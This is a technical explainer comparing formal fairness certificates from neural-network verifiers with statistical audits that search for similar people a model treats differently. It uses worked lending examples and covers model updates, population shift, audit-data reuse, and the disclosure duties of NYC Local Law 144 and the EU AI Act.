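In a fairness report, "certificate" can refer to a proof or to a statistical result. In *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, for example, Xue and colleagues call the confidence interval from their audit an "asymptotically exact certificate". The table below therefore classifies evidence by method, comparing a proof from a sound verifier with an audit that searches for similar people whom the model treats worse.

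| | Proof from a sound verifier | Audit with a search |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone similar to a given person, or every possible input | The population behind the sample, usually as an average or a rate |
| Direction of error | Can overstate unfairness but not understate it | Can understate unfairness, because the search may miss the worst case |
| Probability of error | None if the software is correct; a small chosen rate if the proof relies on random sampling | A chosen Type I error rate, often approximate; a Type II error rate that depends on the sample and the search |
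| Access needed | Weights, except for proofs by random smoothing | Outputs only, or gradients for some searches |
| Computing cost | From under a second per person to hours per network, sometimes without a result | A few queries per person, or several hundred gradient steps |
| Dependence on the data distribution | None for a proof about a person or all inputs, but the share of people with a proof changes with the population | The result applies only to the population sampled |
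| If the model fails | Undecided, unless the verifier also finds a bad pair | Evidence of unfairness above the tolerance |
| If the model passes | The property holds for the stated set | Weak evidence of fairness, unless the test presumed unfairness |

A certificate depends on the verifier being correct, and a verifier is a large program that could contain errors. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a way to check the verifier's output in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each node of the network, the check confirms that the claimed bounds follow from the bounds on the nodes that feed it. An auditor would then have to trust only the checker, not the whole verifier.

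The need for access to a model's weights is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) describes PANDA, a system that combines bound propagation with zero-knowledge proofs. The model's owner computes the bounds, then proves cryptographically that they are valid, which takes much less computation than proving every step of the search for them. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, a proof that small changes to an input don't change the prediction took 5 minutes to produce and 10 seconds to check. An earlier zero-knowledge system for fairness could handle only about 100 parameters. If a sensitive attribute could vary freely, the bounds would be wider and more proofs might fail.

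### An upper bound and a lower bound

Suppose a verifier and an auditor examine the same people. Let $u$ be the share for whom some similar person gets a different decision, $c$ the share for whom the verifier finds a proof, and $s$ the share for whom the auditor finds a bad pair. Then

$$s \le u \le 1 - c.$$

Every bad pair the auditor finds is real, so $s$ is a lower bound on $u$. The verifier can't validly certify anyone who has a bad pair, so $1-c$ is an upper bound. The remaining share, $1-c-s$, consists of people whom the verifier didn't certify and for whom the auditor found no bad pair.

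In the face experiments by Peychev and colleagues, this gap was wide for the ordinary smile classifier. At least 21.6% of faces had a bad pair, since their decision changed at an extreme skin tone, but the true share could have been as high as 99.4%, the share without a certificate. After LASSI training, the range was 0.4% to 2.0%, allowing for the certificates' small probability of error.

The same reasoning applies to audits that measure loss. The gradient search of Maity and colleagues can only raise a person's loss, so the loss ratio it finds lies between 1 and the largest ratio possible within the same distance.

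A confidence interval does not correct an audit's underestimate of the flip rate. Suppose an auditor of Model B replaces each applicant's $x_1$ with one random value instead of trying both extremes. A random value flips the decision for only a third of the applicants whose decision can flip, so the audit value is 0.67%, below the true flip rate of 2%. Among 10,000 applicants, the auditor would expect about 67 flips, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.82%. This limit is correct for the audit value, but the true flip rate is more than twice as high. A larger sample would only bring the limit closer to 0.67%.

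The confidence limit accounts for people who weren't sampled, but not for similar people the search missed. Ma and colleagues raise this objection to repair methods that train on sampled pairs, because no finite sample can represent everyone similar to a person.

The problem disappears when the search is exhaustive, as when it checks both extremes of $x_1$ in the loan model, or when Xue and colleagues' linear program runs on a finite list of kinds of people. An upper confidence limit on the audit value is then a real upper limit on that measure of unfairness.

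### Model B under both kinds of assessment

Model B fails a global proof of attribute-only fairness, but a local proof succeeds for 98% of applicants. If an auditor checks 100 random applicants at both extremes of $x_1$, the probability of seeing no flips is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

The auditor needs 149 applicants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.98 \approx 148.3$, rounded up). The table also includes the other lending rules and one with a much smaller weight on $x_1$.

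| Lending rule | Global attribute-only proof | Applicants with a local proof | Chance of no flips among 100 people | People needed for a 95% chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores $x_1$ ($t = 0$) | Succeeds | 100% | 100% | No flips exist |
| $t = 0.0002$ | Fails | 99.98% | 98% | About 15,000 |
| Model B ($t = 0.02$) | Fails | 98% | 13% | 149 |
| Model A ($t = 0.4$) | Fails | 60% | Almost 0% | 6 |

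These results are compatible because the certificate covers every possible pair of inputs, while the audit estimates how often decisions flip. If the rule is that $x_1$ must never affect a decision, one pair that breaks it is enough to reject Model B, even if an audit finds no flips. A regulator who tolerates a flip rate of 5% can't rely on the failed global proof, because it fails in the same way whether a model flips 40% of decisions or 0.02%.

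The lender can also use local proofs to identify which applicants lack a fairness guarantee. Under Model B, these applicants all have an $x_2$ between 0.49 and 0.51, so the lender could send their applications to a human reviewer. A successful audit gives only a rate for the whole population, so it can't show an applicant whether $x_1$ affected their own decision.

But a proof may fail because of the verifier rather than the model. If Model B computes the same score through the two intermediate neurons $u$ and $v$ from the earlier example, interval bounds cannot certify any applicant. The verifier's upper limit on the flip rate is then 100%, although an audit at both extremes would still correctly estimate the rate at about 2%.

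### Why published results seem to disagree

SenSR passed all ten of Maity and colleagues' audits on the Adult data, although its statistical bound is far too loose at that sample size to guarantee anything useful. A model can behave well even when this upper limit is very high, because the limit has to cover every model that training might have produced. The bound also limits a difference in losses, whereas the audit tests a ratio.

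The theorem behind the bound also makes only a weak assumption about the model. Yurochkin and colleagues point out that the constant $L$ in their theorem is not the $L$ in Dwork's definition and may be much larger. Most models that meet the assumption are therefore not individually fair in any meaningful sense. Evidence that a particular SenSR model is fair has to come from its measured gap or from an audit.

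A model can pass the audit even if some of its decisions flip. In Yurochkin and colleagues' Adult experiment, switching "husband" and "wife" still changed the prediction for 6.6% of people. Maity and colleagues audited different SenSR networks, but a single network could produce both results, because the audit allows some rise in the average loss.

LCIFR, the method of Ruoss and colleagues, is meant to train models so that local proofs succeed. Zhang and Sun still found that changing the sensitive attribute in test data flipped some decisions. On the Bank dataset, 99.94% of people kept their decision, so about five of 9,000 did not. These flips don't refute any certificate, because training alone doesn't certify anyone, and the people whose decisions flipped should all be among those without a certificate.

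For the same network and similarity rule, the share of people whose decisions stay the same in a test can't be lower than the share with a valid certificate. Ruoss and colleagues certified 99.8% of people in the Health dataset when both gender and age could change. Zhang and Sun report only 99.10% consistency on Health when gender alone changes, so the two figures must come from different networks or measure different things. The Law School score, which exactly matches a certified share, is doubtful for a similar reason.

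An auditor can also test a verifier by searching among certified people for similar pairs that the model treats differently, as Peychev and colleagues did. Unless the certificates rely on random sampling, finding such a pair would mean that the verifier has a bug, the model has changed, or the audit uses a broader similarity rule than the proof.

### Retraining

A proof applies only to particular weights, so any retraining requires a new one. Local proofs are often fast enough to redo. At Ruoss and colleagues' average of 0.29 seconds per person, checking all 15,060 people in the Adult test set takes about 73 minutes. Checking the 43,683 people in the Health test set would take a little over eight hours.

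Someone also has to confirm that the certified model is the one in use. In PANDA, the model's owner publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, so the owner can't attach the same proof to other weights. But the commitment doesn't show that the lender uses those weights to decide applications. The lender would need a further proof for each decision. Zhong and colleagues note that most earlier work on zero-knowledge machine learning dealt with proofs about predictions and training.

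Audits have the same problem and can take longer to repeat. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (January 2026), Ajarra and Basu note that comprehensive audits can take several months, during which a company may need to change its model. Yan and Zhang had earlier proposed forbidding changes that alter the model's answers to a set of audit questions. Ajarra and Basu object that these answers determine almost the entire model, so the company could hardly update it.

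Their alternative is for the company to declare which models it might switch to. The auditor then uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate its statistical parity gap and find replacements with the same gap. In a "weak" audit, one such replacement is enough, while a "strong" audit has to find all of them. If the company declares $K$ possible models, the required sample for a weak audit is of the order of

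$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8K}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error and $\delta$ the probability of exceeding it. With $K = 100$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, this is about 70,000 people if one takes the constants literally. Doubling the number of models adds only about 5,000.

For infinite classes of models, Ajarra and Basu count how many different patterns of group treatment the models can produce. For example, with two features and a straight-line cut-off, a model can assign decisions to three people in eight ways, but only five of these are distinct to an auditor measuring the gap between groups. If the class is so flexible that nothing limits these patterns, no finite sample is enough for the audit.

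The experiments replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled people, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on student performance data.

The sample-size argument also applies to individual fairness. An auditor needs about 3,000 people to show that a single model's flip rate is below 0.1%, and about 7,600 to show this for 100 possible replacements with the same overall confidence. The auditor can then approve every replacement that shows no flips, provided the company named the replacements before it saw the sample.

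A replacement model can have the same group gap as the original but treat individuals very differently, so the original's flip rate can't be assumed to hold for the replacement. For example, if a lender that ignores $x_1$ switches to a rule that favours high $x_1$ for some applicants and low $x_1$ for others, the gap can stay at zero while the flip rate rises from 0% to 40%.

Ajarra and Basu also define a measure that is closer to individual fairness, called robust risk:

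$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(z) \ne y\}\Big].$$

If $U(x)$ is the set of people similar to $x$, this is the error rate when each person moves to the similar person on whom the model is most likely to be wrong. They show how their framework extends to this measure. But for a neural network, the auditor would still have to find the maximum for every person and every possible replacement, so an incomplete search would again understate unfairness.

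### Changes in the population

A model can also become less fair in practice without any change to its weights. Suppose the lender starts to attract borderline applicants, so that $x_2$ is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of between 0 and 1. Model B's flip rate rises from 2% to 10%, and Model A's from 40% to 100%. An audit from before the change would understate both rates.

The proofs about individual applicants remain valid, but the share of Model B's applicants with a proof falls from 98% to 90%. A bound on scores over all inputs doesn't change.

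An auditor can sometimes bound in advance how much the flip rate could rise. If no kind of applicant becomes more than $k$ times as common, the flip rate can't grow by more than a factor of $k$. In the example, applicants near the cut-off become five times as common, and Model B's flip rate grows exactly fivefold. Wicker and colleagues' certificates for nearby populations rely on a similar assumption. With either method, the lender should monitor who applies and repeat the assessment when the assumption fails.

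### Reused audit data

Maity and colleagues' theorem requires the model to be independent of the audit data. Reusing the data can break this condition even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose an audit of Model A finds about 40 flips among 100 applicants. The lender then changes the model to ignore $x_1$ for those 100 people only. A second audit of the same people would find no flips, although the flip rate for everyone else would still be 40%.

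Trying several models and keeping the one that passes is a less obvious form of reuse. Xue and colleagues avoid this by auditing the chosen model on data they did not use to train or select it.

The metric can depend on the audit data as well. In the Adult experiment, Maity and colleagues learned the sensitive directions from test data, although their theorem treats the search as fixed in advance. The effect was probably small because they estimated only a few directions from a large sample, but learning the directions from a separate sample would remove the doubt.

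Fresh data don't help if the company reports only its best result. If it audits Model B 20 times, with 100 new applicants each time, the chance that at least one audit finds no flips is about 94%. Proofs about individual people don't have this problem, because trying many models doesn't make a false statement provable. But the certified share can still be too high if the developer chose the model for its score on the test set used to calculate that share.

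### What the law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. Under the city's rules, the audit compares groups. For each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

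If Models A and B screened job applicants grouped by the sign of $x_1$, Model A would select 40% of one group and 60% of the other, for an impact ratio of 0.67. Model B's ratio would be 0.98. Neither a certificate of individual fairness nor a flip audit would replace this calculation.

A good impact ratio is also poor evidence of individual fairness. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, changing the applicant's name changed 1,775 of GPT-5.4-mini's decisions, but the impact ratio between White and Black applicants would still be at least 0.96, because the changes favoring each group nearly cancel out.

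The EU's AI Act is broader and less specific about measurement. It treats many systems for hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, test the systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, document the results and monitor the systems in use. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or specify whether to use proofs or audits. Either could support the required documentation, but neither would be enough alone, because providers also have duties covering data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

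These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### Combining proofs and audits

The most useful combination is an audit that runs a verifier on each person it samples:

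1. Fix the similarity rule, the tolerance and the sample size.
2. Draw a fresh random sample from the population the model will serve.
3. Run the verifier on each person and count those with a proof.
4. Search for bad pairs among the rest and count those with a real violation.
5. Count everyone else as undecided.

The share of people without a proof is at least as large as the share who have a bad pair. An upper confidence limit on the first share is therefore also one on the second, even if the search in step 4 misses violations. This calculation is already possible with the certified shares from Ruoss and colleagues, who describe each as an empirical estimate of a lower bound on the share of people the model treats fairly.

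On Adult, LCIFR could not certify 2.4% of the 15,060 people in the test set under the mixed version of similarity. The 95% upper limit on the uncertified share is about 2.6%, so at most about that share of people from the same population have a similar person who gets a different decision. When only gender could change, LCIFR certified everyone, and the limit is about 0.02%. These limits are reasonable because Ruoss and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation data.

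A loose verifier leaves most people's cases undecided. For the version of Model B with two intermediate neurons, interval bounds would leave 98% of cases undecided, and the search would find violations in the other 2%. The auditor could then use a slower, exact method on the undecided cases. Unless the company supplies zero-knowledge proofs, an outside auditor with only query access to the model can usually only search for violations.

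Certification and audit reports should both state the similarity rule, its source, and whether the tolerance applies to decisions or scores. They should identify the exact version of the model, preferably by a cryptographic fingerprint. They should also compare the model's balanced accuracy with that of a model that gives everyone the same answer, since such a model passes almost any individual fairness test.

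| A certificate should disclose | An audit should disclose |
|---|---|
| Whether percentages refer to people, partitions or volume of the input space | Which population the sample represents and how the auditor drew it |
| The numbers proved, violated and undecided | The number of flips in each direction and the sample size |
| The verifier, its version and its time limit | The search method and how long it ran |
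| Whether the proof covers the deployed model or a smoothed, pruned or rounded version | Whether the test presumed the model fair or unfair, and its error rates |
| Any probability of error and the number of people it applies to | Every earlier audit and every model tested on the same data |

A report should also list the conditions under which it expires. Proofs and audits both need replacing when the weights or the similarity rule change. An audit also needs replacing when the population shifts beyond a limit the auditor sets in advance, such as a doubling in the share of applicants near the cut-off.
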